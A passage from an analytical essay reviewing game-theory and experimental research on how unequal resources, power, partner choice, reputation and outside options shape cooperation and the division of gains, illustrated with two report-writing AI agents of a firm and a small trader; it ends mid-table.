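Colnaghi and colleagues suggest that weak agents in the snowdrift game can accept doing the shared work because others will do it for them when they are strong. This depends on agents being the weaker partner in some pairs and the stronger in others. The firm's agent would be the stronger partner in almost every pair, so the small trader's agent might still gain from doing the work but would rarely get a turn to leave it to someone else.

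In both games, average cooperation falls as α rises, and it falls most where frequent repetition would otherwise have supported a lot of it.

### Returning less than one receives

Each strategy either copies the partner's last move or always defects, so a strong agent cannot settle into cooperating less often than its partner, although that may be the obvious compromise.

Tit-for-tat matches a partner's moves, but not necessarily their value. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) points out that tit-for-tat equalizes payoffs in the ordinary donation game, but that equal payoffs are not the same as fair ones when costs or benefits differ. The paper calls a division fair if each agent gains in proportion to what it would earn from full mutual cooperation. At α = 0.5, a fair division gives the weak agent 11 units for every unit the strong one earns. For the two to earn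 the same, the strong agent would have to cooperate in slightly less than half of the rounds while the weak one cooperated in all of them.

An arrangement in which the strong agent cooperates less often than the weak one can survive where tit-for-tat can't. At α = 0.6, where full reciprocity is out of reach, the weak agent could cooperate every round and the strong one every second round, with any breach ending cooperation for good. The strong agent would then average 0.2 per round and the weak one 0.4, and both would do better by keeping to the arrangement if w exceeds about 0.64. The arrangement wastes half of the possible gain, because the strong agent's help is more valuable and is given only half the time. Still, only equal turn-taking breaks down at α = 0.6, and some cooperation remains possible at higher values of α.

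Some reinforcement learning methods give agents an extra incentive to earn similar amounts. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) found that these methods can reward defection when agents are unequal. Cooperation emerged faster after they measured fairness relative to the range of rewards each agent could earn and changed how the agents were weighted and what feedback they received.

A strong agent may also return less than it receives because it can get away with it. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that extortion readily emerges when people differ in strategic power.

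### Unequal rewards among people

People might refuse to cooperate on unequal terms out of resentment, even when they would gain from cooperating. *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality* (Bland, Bochet and colleagues, 2023) separated resentment from self-interest in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with 770 students. Mutual defection paid 3 each, and a lone defector earned 10 while their partner earned nothing. Depending on the version, mutual cooperation paid 9 each, 6 each, or 9 to one player and 6 to the other. In a fourth version, the players swapped the 9 and the 6 every round.

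A player who earns 6 from mutual cooperation can gain 4 by defecting but then loses 3 in each later round, so cooperating earns more only if w exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57. For a player who earns 9, the threshold is 1/7. If people care only about their own earnings, the unequal game should produce as much cooperation as the game in which both players earn 6, because the player who earns 6 faces the same choice in both. If people resent earning less than their partner, the unequal game should produce less cooperation.

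| Reward for mutual cooperation | Cooperated in first round, w = 0.1 | Cooperated in first round, w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 each | 40% | 70% |
| 9 and 6, swapping every round | Not tested | 50% |
| 9 and 6, fixed roles | 12% | 32% |
| 6 each | 11% | 34% |

Raising one player's reward from 6 to 9 had no detectable effect on cooperation, but swapping roles did, even though the pair's total reward was the same as with fixed roles. The comparison between swapped and fixed roles is the closest the experiment comes to Colnaghi and colleagues' model, in which the total stays constant while its division changes, and the effect is in the same direction as in the model.

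At 0.8, w was above each version's threshold, so cooperation was possible in every version. Bland and colleagues also calculated a stricter threshold that fits the results better. It is the value of w needed for starting with cooperation to be the better choice when a partner is equally likely to reciprocate or always defect. This threshold is 0.40 for 9 each, 0.59 with swapping, and 0.70 for the other two versions, which matches the order of the cooperation rates.

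In the unequal game, one player's weak incentive to cooperate seems to have discouraged both players. Bland and colleagues estimate that 54% of the players with the weak incentive always defected, as did 43% of their partners, who stood to earn 9 and had a strong incentive to cooperate. When both players stood to earn 9, the estimate was 12%. The players with the strong incentive presumably defected because they expected their partners to.

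Bland and colleagues also measured how much each student disliked being behind or ahead of others. Dislike of being behind had no effect on cooperation. Students who disliked being ahead tended to cooperate more, whether or not the rewards were equal.

The word "power" can mislead in this experiment, because the player who earned 6 had the least to lose if cooperation ended, like Colnaghi and colleagues' high-power agent, but probably did not feel powerful. In earlier experiments that Colnaghi and colleagues review, people with less to gain from cooperation were more tempted to defect, while those with more to gain were more willing to start cooperating and slower to retaliate.

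Inequality can also affect what people believe others will do. Teyssier and Wieczorek (2022), in *Inequality, Social Norms and Cooperation*, found that inequality made cooperation less likely, mainly by changing the social norm. Their experiment concerned people who interact only irregularly. According to the journal version, *Inequality, social norms and cooperation* (2025), the players were unequal when both defected, whereas Bland and colleagues' players were equal when both defected and unequal when both cooperated. Someone who depends on changing partners may also have more reason to care about the norm than someone who can watch a single partner's behavior.

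### Power to punish

A strong partner can make others more cooperative if its strength is the ability to punish more severely. In *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2016) had 120 students choose in each round how long to cooperate, from zero to five seconds. Each player earned one unit for every second that both cooperated. The first player to stop took a bonus of six units, and the two players split the bonus if they stopped together. Each could then pay one unit to punish the other. A weak player's punishment took one unit from its target, and a strong player's took six.

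Everyone played one game of 50 rounds with a partner of their own type and one with a partner of the other type. The median cooperation times, in seconds, were:

| | With a weak partner | With a strong partner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak player | 2.51 | 3.32 |
| Strong player | 3.24 | 3.85 |

Both strong and weak players cooperated longer with strong partners, though individual players varied widely. Punishment itself doesn't seem to have been the cause. Players who had cooperated for less time than their partner were no more likely to increase that time after being punished, and both types often punished back. Bone and colleagues suggest that the threat of punishment was enough. But the threat doesn't explain why strong players cooperated as much with weak partners as weak players did with strong ones. Strong players may have expected cooperation and returned it.

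The result is compatible with Colnaghi and colleagues' threshold because power means something different in this game. A weak player could take the bonus as easily as a strong one, and its defection did just as much damage, so the strong player had as much to lose from the end of cooperation as the weak one. The strong player had an additional way to hurt the weak player, but this didn't reduce the weak player's leverage.

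In this experiment, pairs of strong players cooperated most, pairs of weak players least, and mixed pairs came in between. Having a strong partner was associated with more cooperation, whether or not the two players had equal power. Colnaghi and colleagues therefore give inequality too much credit when they conclude that unequal power to punish raised cooperation.

Either player's only form of exit was to sit out a round. Weak players did this in 7% of rounds with a strong partner, compared with 1% when both were weak, and were more likely to do it after a strong partner had punished them. *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) reports an earlier experiment in which players could only cooperate or defect. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated, and punishing them as well brought no further benefit.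 Players sat out about 11% of rounds in that version, against 3% in the later one, probably because a player whose partner defected could lose money in the earlier game but usually still earned something in the later one.

### When the stronger partner also pays less

In the donation game, a high-power agent gives up the same c as any other agent when it donates. In a public goods game, a more productive player has a smaller net loss on each unit it contributes, because its own share of the return is larger.

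Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, worked out when players who differ in both endowment and productivity can sustain full contributions. In a pair that splits the pot equally, a player with endowment e₁ and productivity r₁ keeps contributing if

w ≥ (2 − r₁)e₁/(r₂e₂),

where e₂ and r₂ belong to its partner. The numerator reflects what the player saves by withholding its contribution and the denominator what it loses when its partner retaliates. Suppose A has a productivity of 1.9 and B one of 1.3, and they divide 100 units of endowment in different ways.

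| A's endowment | B's endowment | w that A needs | w that B needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

With equal endowments, the less productive player is the one tempted to withhold. Giving that player less to contribute reduces the temptation and lets its partner withhold more in retaliation. The pair can therefore sustain cooperation at w = 0.3 with a 75/25 split in favor of A, the more productive player, but not with equal endowments. The minimum w needed for cooperation is lowest, at about 0.17, when A has 69% of the total. If both players have a productivity of 1.6, a 75/25 split raises this minimum from 0.25 to 0.75, so unequal endowments alone make cooperation harder to sustain.

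At the 75/25 split, A is also very powerful in Colnaghi and colleagues' sense. Its full contribution is worth 71.25 units to B, and B's is worth 16.25 to A. After receiving its own share of the return, A loses only 3.75 units by contributing, while B loses 8.75. If B holds the 75 units instead, it loses 26.25 by contributing fully and receives only 23.75 from A's contribution, so no amount of repetition can make the exchange worthwhile for B.

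Hauser and colleagues tested these combinations with about 40 pairs of people in each condition. Pairs gained the most when the more productive player had the larger endowment, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive player had it. Rich players usually matched the fraction their partner gave if they were the more productive player, but often matched only the amount if they were less productive. Wang and colleagues later found the same pattern in a larger sample. Both players gave everything in 43.5% of rounds when the richer one was more productive, but in only 18.3% when the richer one was less productive.

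*Fostering Sustainable Cooperation through Strategic Resource Allocation and Utilization on Social Networks* (Li, Wu and Su, 2025) extends the calculation to agents that belong to several groups at once. Agents with large endowments, low productivity and few groups are likely to abandon full cooperation first. An agent in few groups receives less from others' contributions, so it has less to lose if those contributions stop. If all agents belong to the same number of groups and are equally productive, equal endowments sustain cooperation at the lowest w. When productivity varies, some unequal division of endowments sustains cooperation at values of w where an equal division does not.

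When some agents belong to more groups than others, equal endowments can fail to support full cooperation even if everyone is equally productive. Li and colleagues calculated thresholds for 78,500 random networks and found that, with equal endowments, full cooperation was possible at some w in 96.3% of them. Giving only 10% of the total to the quarter of agents with the fewest groups raised this share to 99.8%. But it lowered the threshold in only 63% of networks, so this division would not suit all of them. The calculations show which contributions could be stable but don't test whether agents would learn to make them.

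The best level of inequality also depends on the aim. In *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, Hubner, Staab and colleagues (2024) compared the division of endowments that maximizes the group's total earnings with the one that keeps cooperation possible at the lowest w. Both give more productive players larger endowments, but the second is less unequal.

### What a choice of partner would change

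If the strong agent can go elsewhere, its decision also depends on its outside option. Let v be what it expects to earn per round after it has defected and its partner has left. In Colnaghi and colleagues' donation game, the condition for reciprocating then becomes

w > c/[(1 − α)b − v].

With a fixed partner, v is 0 because both agents defect after the first defection. At α = 0.5, with b = 1 and c = 0.4 as before, the threshold is 0.8. It rises to 0.89 if v is 0.05 and to 1 if v is 0.1. The strong agent earns only 0.1 per round from cooperating, so even a modest outside option can remove its incentive to cooperate. A reputation that follows it to new partners would lower v, and could push it below 0 if having no partner gave the agent a negative payoff.

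Partner choice can also raise the value of continuing. In this model, two agents of equal power each receive b, so a strong agent with a strong partner needs w to be only 0.4. This helps the strong pair but not the weak agents they passed over.

A weak agent may still benefit if its strong partner also has a more valuable partner to lose. Suppose a strong agent cooperates with one equal and one weak partner, and both leave for good if it cheats either of them. It can save 0.8 by cheating both at once, but then loses 0.7 in every later round, so it keeps cooperating with both if w exceeds 0.53. If both partners were weak, the threshold for w would still be 0.8, because cheating two weak partners doubles both the gain and the loss. The equal partner therefore protects the weak one, but only if it is willing to give up a good partnership because the strong agent cheated someone else.

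## Who ends up with whom when partners differ in resources

The value a partner provides depends on how much its full effort would be worth and what share of that effort it is willing to make. An agent therefore gains nothing from a rich partner that makes no effort, and may gain little from a poor partner that makes its full effort.

The public goods game of Stallen and colleagues allows an exact comparison. A partner who contributes a share s of its endowment e, at productivity r, brings the other player

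s × e × r/2,

because the pair splits the pot equally. For the four types of player in the experiment, this gives:

| Type | Endowment | Productivity | Value to the partner of a full contribution | Share that matches the poorest type's full contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, productive | 75 | 1.7 | 63.75 | 25% |
| Rich, less productive | 75 | 1.3 | 48.75 | 33% |
| Poor, productive | 25 | 1.7 | 21.25 | 76% |
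| Poor, less productive | 25 | 1.3 | 16.25 | 100% |

A rich, productive player can keep about three quarters of its endowment and still be as good a partner as a poor, less productive one who keeps nothing. The poor player can't make itself a better partner, because it already gives everything. The rich player has to give much more only when it competes with players of similar means. If a rich, less productive player is available and gives everything, the rich, productive player has to give at least 76% of its endowment to be the better choice.

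The partner also has to agree. Two rich, productive players who both give everything finish the round with 127.5 units each. If one of them pairs with the poorest type instead and both give everything, each finishes with 80. That is only 5 more than the rich player could have had by keeping its endowment, while the poor player would have earned 32.5 with a partner of its own type. So everyone has reason to want a rich, productive partner, but the rich, productive players have reason to accept only each other. Once they have paired off, the rich, less productive players are the best partners left, and they too do best with each other. The next type down also pairs with its own type, and the poorest players end up together because no one else accepts them.

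### How people sorted themselves

Stallen and colleagues recruited 336 people and formed groups of eight, randomly assigning two players to each of four types. In half of the groups, a program chose the partners so that everyone met each type six times in 24 rounds. In the other half, players ranked the types before every round. The program paired people whose first choices matched, then moved on to second choices, and so on.

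When players could choose a partner, 65% of all first choices went to the rich, productive type. According to the supplement by Stallen and colleagues, fewer than 7% went to the poorest. Rich, productive players got the type they wanted in 84% of rounds and spent 73% of rounds with each other. The poorest players spent 67% of rounds with their own type, although they had ranked it first in only 17%. They ended up together because other players refused them, so the final pairs alone don't show whom players preferred.

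Partnerships between two rich, productive players lasted 9.7 rounds on average, while those between a rich, productive player and one of the poorest lasted 1.4, which left little opportunity to reciprocate. Under Hauser and colleagues' condition for fixed pairs, a rich, productive player needs a continuation probability w of only 0.18 to keep contributing fully with a partner of its own type, but 0.69 with a partner of the poorest type. An average of 1.4 rounds corresponds to a w of about 0.3, well below 0.69. Since each group had only two players of each type, people who stayed with their own type also stayed with the same person and could reciprocate as fixed partners do.

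At the start of the game, most players ranked the rich, productive type first. Rich, productive players continued to do so, while the other types increasingly ranked their own type first. Stallen and colleagues suggest that these players had learned that they were unlikely to get the most popular partners, or wanted to avoid rejection. They may also have disliked how those partners behaved. When paired with another type, rich, productive players contributed only about 40% of their endowments, compared with about 60% from other partners. Part of this gap may arise because rich, productive players who cooperated well with each other tended to stay together, leaving less cooperative ones to pair with other types. Even at 40%, though, a rich, productive partner brought 25.5 units, more than a poor, productive one could bring by giving everything. Players who stopped asking for rich, productive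 partners therefore gave up a good return, if those partners would have accepted them.

Contributions fell from about 62% of endowments to about 52% when the program assigned partners, and stayed near 60% when players had a choice. That average combines a rise in the five groups from an online recruitment platform with a fall in the 16 groups from a university. People contributed 71% on average with a rich, productive partner and 51% with one of the poorest. Whatever the partner's type, they gave about 14 percentage points more if they had ranked that type first.

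A rich player who neither gave nor received anything would have finished with 1,800 units, and a poor player with 600. The surplus in the table is the amount each type earned above these totals.

| Type | Final units, partner assigned | Final units, partner chosen | Surplus, assigned | Surplus, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, productive | 2,265 | 2,592 | 465 | 792 |
| Rich, less productive | 2,058 | 2,078 | 258 | 278 |
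| Poor, productive | 983 | 922 | 383 | 322 |
| Poor, less productive | 880 | 738 | 280 | 138 |

Letting players choose their partners raised the surplus of the rich, productive players by 70% and halved that of the poorest. The rich players started with 3 times as much as the poorest, and ended with 2.6 times as much when partners were assigned and 3.5 times as much when they were chosen.

Who pairs with whom affects who receives the gains, but it changes the total only if it also changes how much people contribute. A contributed unit creates the same value whoever the partner is. If two rich, productive players and two of the poorest all give everything, they produce 320 units in total, whether they sort by type or mix. In the experiment, average final holdings were about 2% higher when players could choose partners, a difference that could easily be chance.

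Players ranked types without seeing anyone's record, so a poor player who had given everything could not show this to a new partner. Agents with a public log might choose differently.

### Wealth against generosity

In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay tested how people choose between richer and fairer partners. They gave some participants $2.50 and others $0.50, and each could send either half or a fifth of it to someone else. Another 489 people each saw what two of these givers had done and chose one to receive money from in a second game. The most relevant comparison here is between a rich giver who had sent a fifth, or 50 cents, and a poor giver who had sent half, or 25 cents. Choosing the rich giver would earn more, provided that both givers had the same amount as before and sent the same share of it.

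But they might not stay rich and poor. The choosers knew that there was a 10% or a 50% chance that the rich giver would have the small endowment next time and the poor giver the large one. If each kept giving the same share, the expected payments and actual choices were:

| Chance that wealth switches | Expected from rich, stingy giver | Expected from poor, fair giver | Chose rich, stingy | Chose poor, fair | No preference |
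|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.46 | $0.35 | 37% | 49% | 13% |
| 50% | $0.30 | $0.75 | 12% | 74% | 14% |

When wealth was unstable, most people chose the poor, fair giver, who was both more generous and more profitable. When wealth was fairly stable, the poor giver still led 49 to 37, but that lead could be chance. It is more telling that the rich giver didn't win, even though choosing the poor one cost an expected 11 cents.

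Choosers did take wealth into account. When both givers had sent half and wealth was stable, 37 of the 41 choosers with a preference took the rich one. Raihani and Barclay suggest that some choosers gave up money to punish stinginess. Choosers didn't know that a rejected giver would play again anyway, so they may have thought they were shutting the stingy giver out of the game. An agent that only maximizes its expected payoff would lack this motive and would have taken the rich giver when the chance of switching was 10%.

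If p is the chance that wealth switches, an agent of that kind can expect an average of 0.50 − 0.40p dollars from the rich, stingy giver and 0.25 + p dollars from the poor, fair one. The poor giver becomes the better choice once p exceeds about 18%. This assumes that generosity is more stable than wealth, as it was in the experiment, where 268 of 298 givers sent the same share both times.

Children seem at first to have the opposite preference. In *Children avoid inefficient but fair partners in a cooperative game* (Prétôt, Gonzalez and McAuliffe, 2020), 143 children aged six to nine chose between two absent partners. One had accepted a division of candy and the other had rejected it, which meant that nobody got any. Depending on the condition, the division was four candies for the partner and one for another child, the reverse, or one each. The children overwhelmingly chose partners who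 had accepted, whatever the division. When they explained why, 68% mentioned the candy or getting more of it, and only 11% mentioned fairness.

This is weak evidence that children care more about wealth than about generosity. A partner who turns down four candies because another child would get only one is being fair, but leaves that child with nothing. Children also avoided partners who had rejected an equal split, which isn't fair, so they may simply have disliked people who throw candy away. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that followed, the younger children cooperated with the partners they had picked in only 11% of games and the older ones in 17%, and neither the partner's earlier decision nor the type of division made a clear difference.

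*Children's Trait Inference and Partner Choice in a Cooperative Game* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Stavans and colleagues, 2025) better tests whether people prefer able partners or willing ones. Players watched animated creatures crack coconuts for berries and then picked one to play with. Some creatures were fast and some were slow, and some gave up their own berries to help another creature. When choosing between a fast, selfish partner and a slow, helpful one, children aged seven to ten in Vienna chose the fast one about 60% of the time and Japanese adults did so 64% of the time, while Hungarian adults were evenly divided.

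The rules of the game help explain why skill did so well. Some coconuts held berries for both players, so a fast partner earned berries for the other player even when working only for itself. A rich giver in Raihani and Barclay's experiment was useful to others only if it was willing to give. Children may also have had trouble recognizing helpfulness. When the creatures differed only in helpfulness, the children in Vienna did not reliably pick the helpful one, though they did pick the fast one when only speed differed. *Partner perceptions during brief online interactions shape partner selection and cooperation* makes the related point that the task matters too, since a friendly but incompetent surgeon is a poor choice for a complex operation.

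Choosers who care only about what they will receive should therefore compare two ratios: the share of its means that the generous partner gives relative to the rich partner's share, and the rich partner's likely means next time relative to the generous partner's. In Raihani and Barclay's experiment, the first ratio was 2.5. The second was 5 if the difference in wealth was certain to last, about 3.3 if there was a 10% chance that the partners would switch wealth levels, and 1 if that chance was 50%. The generous partner is the better choice when the gap in wealth is small or temporary and the gap in willingness to give is large and lasting. Generosity matters less when a selfish partner's ability benefits others anyway. People sometimes choose the generous partner even when the rich one would probably give them more, because they will accept a smaller return to avoid a stingy partner.

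Of the two report-writing agents, the firm's does checks worth 5 units and the small trader's does checks worth 2. If the small trader's agent does every check it owes, it is the better partner only when the firm's agent does fewer than 40% of its own. If the two agents were as likely to swap computing budgets as to keep them, and the value of their checks moved with the budgets, the firm's agent would be the worse choice as soon as it skipped any checks.

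### When both wealth and conduct are visible

Wealth remains an advantage even when people can see each other's records. Melamed, Simpson and colleagues (2022), in *Inequality and cooperation in social networks*, placed 1,080 people in 40 networks, where each person began with about four partners. In every round, participants chose a single amount, from 0 to 50 units, to give to each of their partners. Every three rounds, they could drop one partner and propose a partnership to someone else, which formed only if that person accepted. Before proposing, they could see each candidate's wealth and how much the candidate had given in the previous round.

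Melamed and colleagues started some networks with equal wealth and others with unequal wealth. They also varied whether a gift was worth more when it came from a richer giver. When it was not, recipients got double what the giver had paid.

People decided which partners to drop mainly by how those partners had behaved. They chose new partners by both behavior and wealth, and the estimated effect of wealth was about twice as large in networks where a rich partner's gifts were worth more. People in those networks also gave more to their richer partners, while people in the other networks gave richer partners less. Rich participants kept more of their partnerships as a result, and the number of partners each person had became more unequal.

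By the end, 15.5% of participants had lost all their partners. The risk was highest where wealth was unequal from the start and rich partners' gifts were worth more, even though isolated people in those networks had cooperated more than isolated people elsewhere. Melamed and colleagues conclude that the poor are more likely to be excluded despite cooperating more. They may well be right, but the higher risk is a difference between kinds of network, with wealth and cooperation held at their averages, so it doesn't establish that the poor members were the ones left without partners. The records also covered only the latest round, so the record of someone who had cooperated for a long time looked little better than that of someone who had just started.

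However, reputation does not necessarily increase inequality. *The effects of reputation on inequality in network cooperation games* (Tsvetkova, 2021) separates two questions that a single measure of inequality can conflate: how far apart people's final earnings are, and whether people who cooperate more also earn more. The paper measures the second by the correlation between the share of rounds in which a person cooperated and their earnings.

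Tsvetkova began with a simulation of 100 agents that play a Prisoner's Dilemma in a network. Some always cooperate, some always defect, and the rest cooperate if enough of their partners did so in the last round. When a program reshuffles the network at random, reputation makes earnings more equal, because partners who know a defector's record retaliate. When agents can replace defecting partners, the effect of reputation depends on the mix of agents. Without reputation, earnings are most unequal when many agents always cooperate and can be exploited, whereas with reputation they are most unequal when many always defect, because the other agents isolate them. In both kinds of network, reputation nearly always strengthens the link between cooperation and earnings.

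She then reanalyzed nine experiments with people. When partners were assigned at random, earnings were less unequal with reputation than without it in seven of eight comparisons. When people chose their partners, earnings were more unequal with reputation in ten of 23 comparisons and less unequal in the rest, so there was no general trend. Inequality clearly increased in only one experiment. In its version without reputation, people could not see what their own partners had done, so they could not tell whom to drop.

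The link between cooperating and earning was stronger with reputation in six of the eight comparisons with random partners, too few to rule out chance. With chosen partners, the pattern was clear only after Tsvetkova set aside eight comparisons in which more than 95% of choices were cooperative. In those eight, the ability to drop defectors had already produced nearly full cooperation, so reputation could add little. Only one of the nine experiments varied both reputation and how partners met, so the contrast between random and chosen partners comes mostly from comparing different studies.

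All the participants in the network experiments with chosen partners faced the same decision, and most had a similar number of partners. Large differences in resources would change the correlation between cooperation and earnings. In Stallen and colleagues' game, two of the poorest players who give everything finish a round with 32.5 units each, while two rich players who give nothing finish with 75. A reputation system could make earnings rise with cooperation across that gap only if it paired rich players with poor ones. Tsvetkova herself notes that the correlation means less when an arbitrary advantage makes it easier for some people to cooperate. Among unequal agents, a fairer test would be whether each one gains more by cooperating than by defecting from the same starting position.

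### More cooperation with fewer partners

Sorting by wealth can even help cooperation to spread. *Inequality as information* (Johnson and Smirnov, 2018) simulates a strategy in which an agent sees what others have earned in past games, chooses the partner whose total is closest to its own, and always cooperates. This strategy can invade a population of defectors and then hold out against them. It works because cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff, so accumulated payoffs reflect how an agent has played, and cooperators tend to find each other by looking for someone equally rich. The endowments in Stallen and colleagues' experiment were random and carried no such information, so sorting by them brought rich players together whether or not they were cooperative.

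If partners sort by endowment, a designer might want to force them to mix. Snijder, Stallen and Gross (2024) estimated the effect of doing this in *Decision-makers self-servingly navigate the equality-efficiency trade-off of free partner choice*. They gave 400 people the same four types, asked each person to rank the types once, and asked how much they would contribute with each type of partner. The rich, productive type again got most of the first choices (80%), and 82% of people ranked the poorest type last. When they simulated pairings from these answers, 88% of pairs contained two players of the same type.

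They then calculated what would happen in a population of only rich, productive players and the poorest type. Pairing players of the same type gave a Gini index of 0.28. Mixing the types cut it to 0.14 but also lowered total earnings. Since a contributed unit creates the same value with any partner, the whole loss must come from people contributing less. Participants said they would give 49% of their endowments with a rich, productive partner and 41% with one of the poorest. These were one-time answers, so they don't reflect any trust a mixed pair might build over many rounds.

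People disagreed about whether the loss was worth accepting. Snijder and colleagues asked their participants, and 100 outsiders with no stake in the game, to create types and pair them up. Among those who created the two extreme types, outsiders and players of the poorest type most often paired them with each other. Rich, productive players were much more likely to keep them apart, which earned their own type more. Yet even the outsiders thought players should contribute more when paired with their own type than with others. If rich players in mixed pairs share that view, they may feel entitled to contribute less.

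A system that chooses partners can have a high rate of cooperation and still offer very little to some of its members. If an agent that nobody accepts drops out of the count, the average contribution among active pairs may rise. A measure of inclusion would have to count that agent and record whether the poorest agents' partnerships are worth anything. In Stallen and colleagues' experiment, the matching program found everyone a partner, yet the poorest players lost half of their surplus.

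A temporary setback can also lead to exclusion. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* presents a model in which agents that can easily find new partners have less reason to protect the ones they have. They help when others are watching, but may replace a partner that needs a lot of help. This worsens what evolutionary psychologists call the banker's paradox: those who most need a loan are the worst credit risks. If the small trader's agent loses half its computing budget for a month, its partners may leave, even if it has never missed a check. They would have more reason to stay if it were hard to replace, for instance if no other agent knew its regional market as well.

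## How gains are divided when one side can leave more easily

An agent that is hard to replace can also ask for better terms, depending on its own outside option and its partner's, meaning what each could get by leaving. Say the firm's agent and the small trader's agent create 10 units of value a month by working together, and can divide it however they agree. The firm's agent could earn 6 elsewhere. The small trader's agent could earn only 1, because better-placed agents have turned it down. Neither will accept less than its outside option, which accounts for 7 of the 10 units. If they split the remaining 3 equally, the firm's agent gets 7.5 and the small trader's agent gets 2.5.

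An agent with outside option a, whose partner has outside option b, gets (10 + a − b)/2. Each unit that the small trader's agent adds to its outside option therefore raises its share by half a unit and lowers its partner's by the same amount. If both agents could earn only 1 elsewhere, each would get 5.

Dividing the remainder equally is an assumption, since any split between 6/4 and 9/1 gives both agents at least as much as they would get by leaving. Economists often reach the 7.5/2.5 split by treating outside options as what each side receives if talks fail. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) argued that an outside option should affect the deal only if the agent would really take it. Suppose the two agents would otherwise split the 10 units equally. An agent offered 5 has no reason to leave for 1, or even for 4, so its partner can ignore the threat. The firm's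 agent would leave for 6, so its partner has to match that offer but doesn't have to beat it.

| Small trader's agent could earn elsewhere | Remainder | Firm / trader, remainder divided equally | Firm / trader, only credible threats count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7.5 / 2.5 | 6 / 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 / 3 | 6 / 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6.5 / 3.5 | 6 / 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 / 4 | 6 / 4 |

Above 4, no division would keep both agents in the partnership. Below that, the weaker agent's share depends heavily on the rule for dividing the gains. If the two divide the remainder equally, even a mediocre alternative improves the weaker agent's terms. If only credible threats to leave count, a better alternative doesn't help the weaker agent until it is good enough to leave for.

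In Binmore and colleagues' experiment, the prediction based on credible threats did well against the conventional one. Navarro and Veszteg compared more rules in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (2020), giving pairs of people in Paris and Tokyo five minutes to chat and exchange offers, in up to 12 situations with different payoffs. The most common agreement was an equal split of the whole amount, but the rule based on credible threats came closest to the agreements on average, followed by equal division of the remainder.

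In five of the 12 situations, an equal split gave one person less than they would have had without a deal, and a significant fraction of pairs agreed to it anyway. They rarely did so when it would have left that person with at least 62% less than their fallback payoff. In the example, an equal split would give the firm's agent 5 units, which is 17% less than its fallback of 6, so people in its position might well accept. *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) also found that people make less use of a strong position than theory predicts, even when they have earned it.

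Language models may make even less use of a strong bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models of the GPT-4.1 generation opened with extreme demands whether their position was strong or weak, and conceded more when it was strong. Models also differ in bargaining skill. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that a model's provider was a better predictor of who gained than its capability was.

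Outside options also affect whether the two sides cooperate at all. Khodarinova and Webb's *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context* models a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that either player can end for good, after which both receive the same fixed payoff in every round. The game's payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If the fixed payoff is above 3, everyone ends up alone. If it is below 1, an established population of defectors can persist, as in the ordinary repeated game.

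Between those values, the option to leave can help cooperation. With a 90% chance of surviving to the next round and a payoff of 2.5 for living alone, players who cooperate until their partner defects and then leave take over from any starting mix of cooperators, defectors and loners. Defectors die out because loners do better than pairs of defectors. But a good payoff for living alone also means that defectors lose less when their partners leave, because they receive it too. If the chance of survival is 75%, defectors persist as one eighth of the population.

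### When both sides can find other partners

The outside options of 6 and 1 were simply given. In a population of agents choosing partners, an agent's outside option is what other agents would offer it, and those offers depend on the outside options of the agents that make them. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, simulated how the offers evolve:

1. Each of 500 agents can produce either 1 or 2 units of a resource per unit of time. Chance determines which, so offspring don't inherit their parents' productivity.
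2. Two agents without partners meet, and chance picks one of them to divide whatever they produce together.
3. The other agent knows what share the divider would give it. If that share is below the minimum it accepts, both go back to looking.
4. If it accepts, the pair produces the sum of the two agents' outputs until chance separates them.
5. At the end of a generation, agents that have accumulated more leave more offspring. These inherit the shares their parents offered and the minimums they accepted, with occasional mutations.

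Both the offers and the minimums can depend on how productive each agent is. At the start, dividers offer nothing and everyone accepts any offer.

When agents could find new partners quickly compared with how long partnerships lasted, dividers offered their partners more over the generations. Less productive dividers eventually gave more productive partners 66% of the joint output, and more productive dividers gave less productive partners 33%. Equally productive agents split the output in half. These shares matched what each agent contributed. When new partners were hard to find, offers stayed low in every kind of pair, so the divider kept most of the output even if it had produced less than half.

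Debove and colleagues explain the result by what each agent gives up when it accepts a partner. Two of the more productive agents make 4 units together, or 2 each on average. A less productive agent that wants one of them as a partner has to offer 2 of the 3 units they would make. It should keep the third, because 2 is enough for it to be chosen and it could earn 1 with a partner of its own type. The outside options of 2 and 1 add up to the whole output, so nothing is left to bargain over, as in the last row of the table above.

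This result first requires that agents lose little by refusing a bad offer. An agent that faces a long search has to accept what it is offered. Agents also have to know what a potential partner will give them. Debove and colleagues assume that reputations are known and reliable, and acknowledge that they didn't model how reputations form. Either agent may end up dividing the gains, so the less productive agents have the same right to refuse as the others.

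The result also depends on a pair's output being the sum of what each partner contributes. Suppose a mixed pair could produce 4 units instead of 3, perhaps because the small trader's agent knows a market that the firm's agent doesn't. Outside options of 2 and 1 would then leave 1 unit over, and competition for partners would no longer determine who gets it.

The exact form of the agents matters less. In another set of simulations, productivity varied continuously between 1 and 2, and small neural networks set the offers and minimums. Agents again ended up receiving an amount equal to their own productivity.

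### Equal shares and proportional shares

Debove and colleagues call this outcome fair because shares are proportional to contributions. An agent that contributes little can receive much less under a proportional split than under an equal one. The table shows what an agent that produces 1 unit would receive with different partners.

| Partner produces | Joint output | Equal share | Proportional share |
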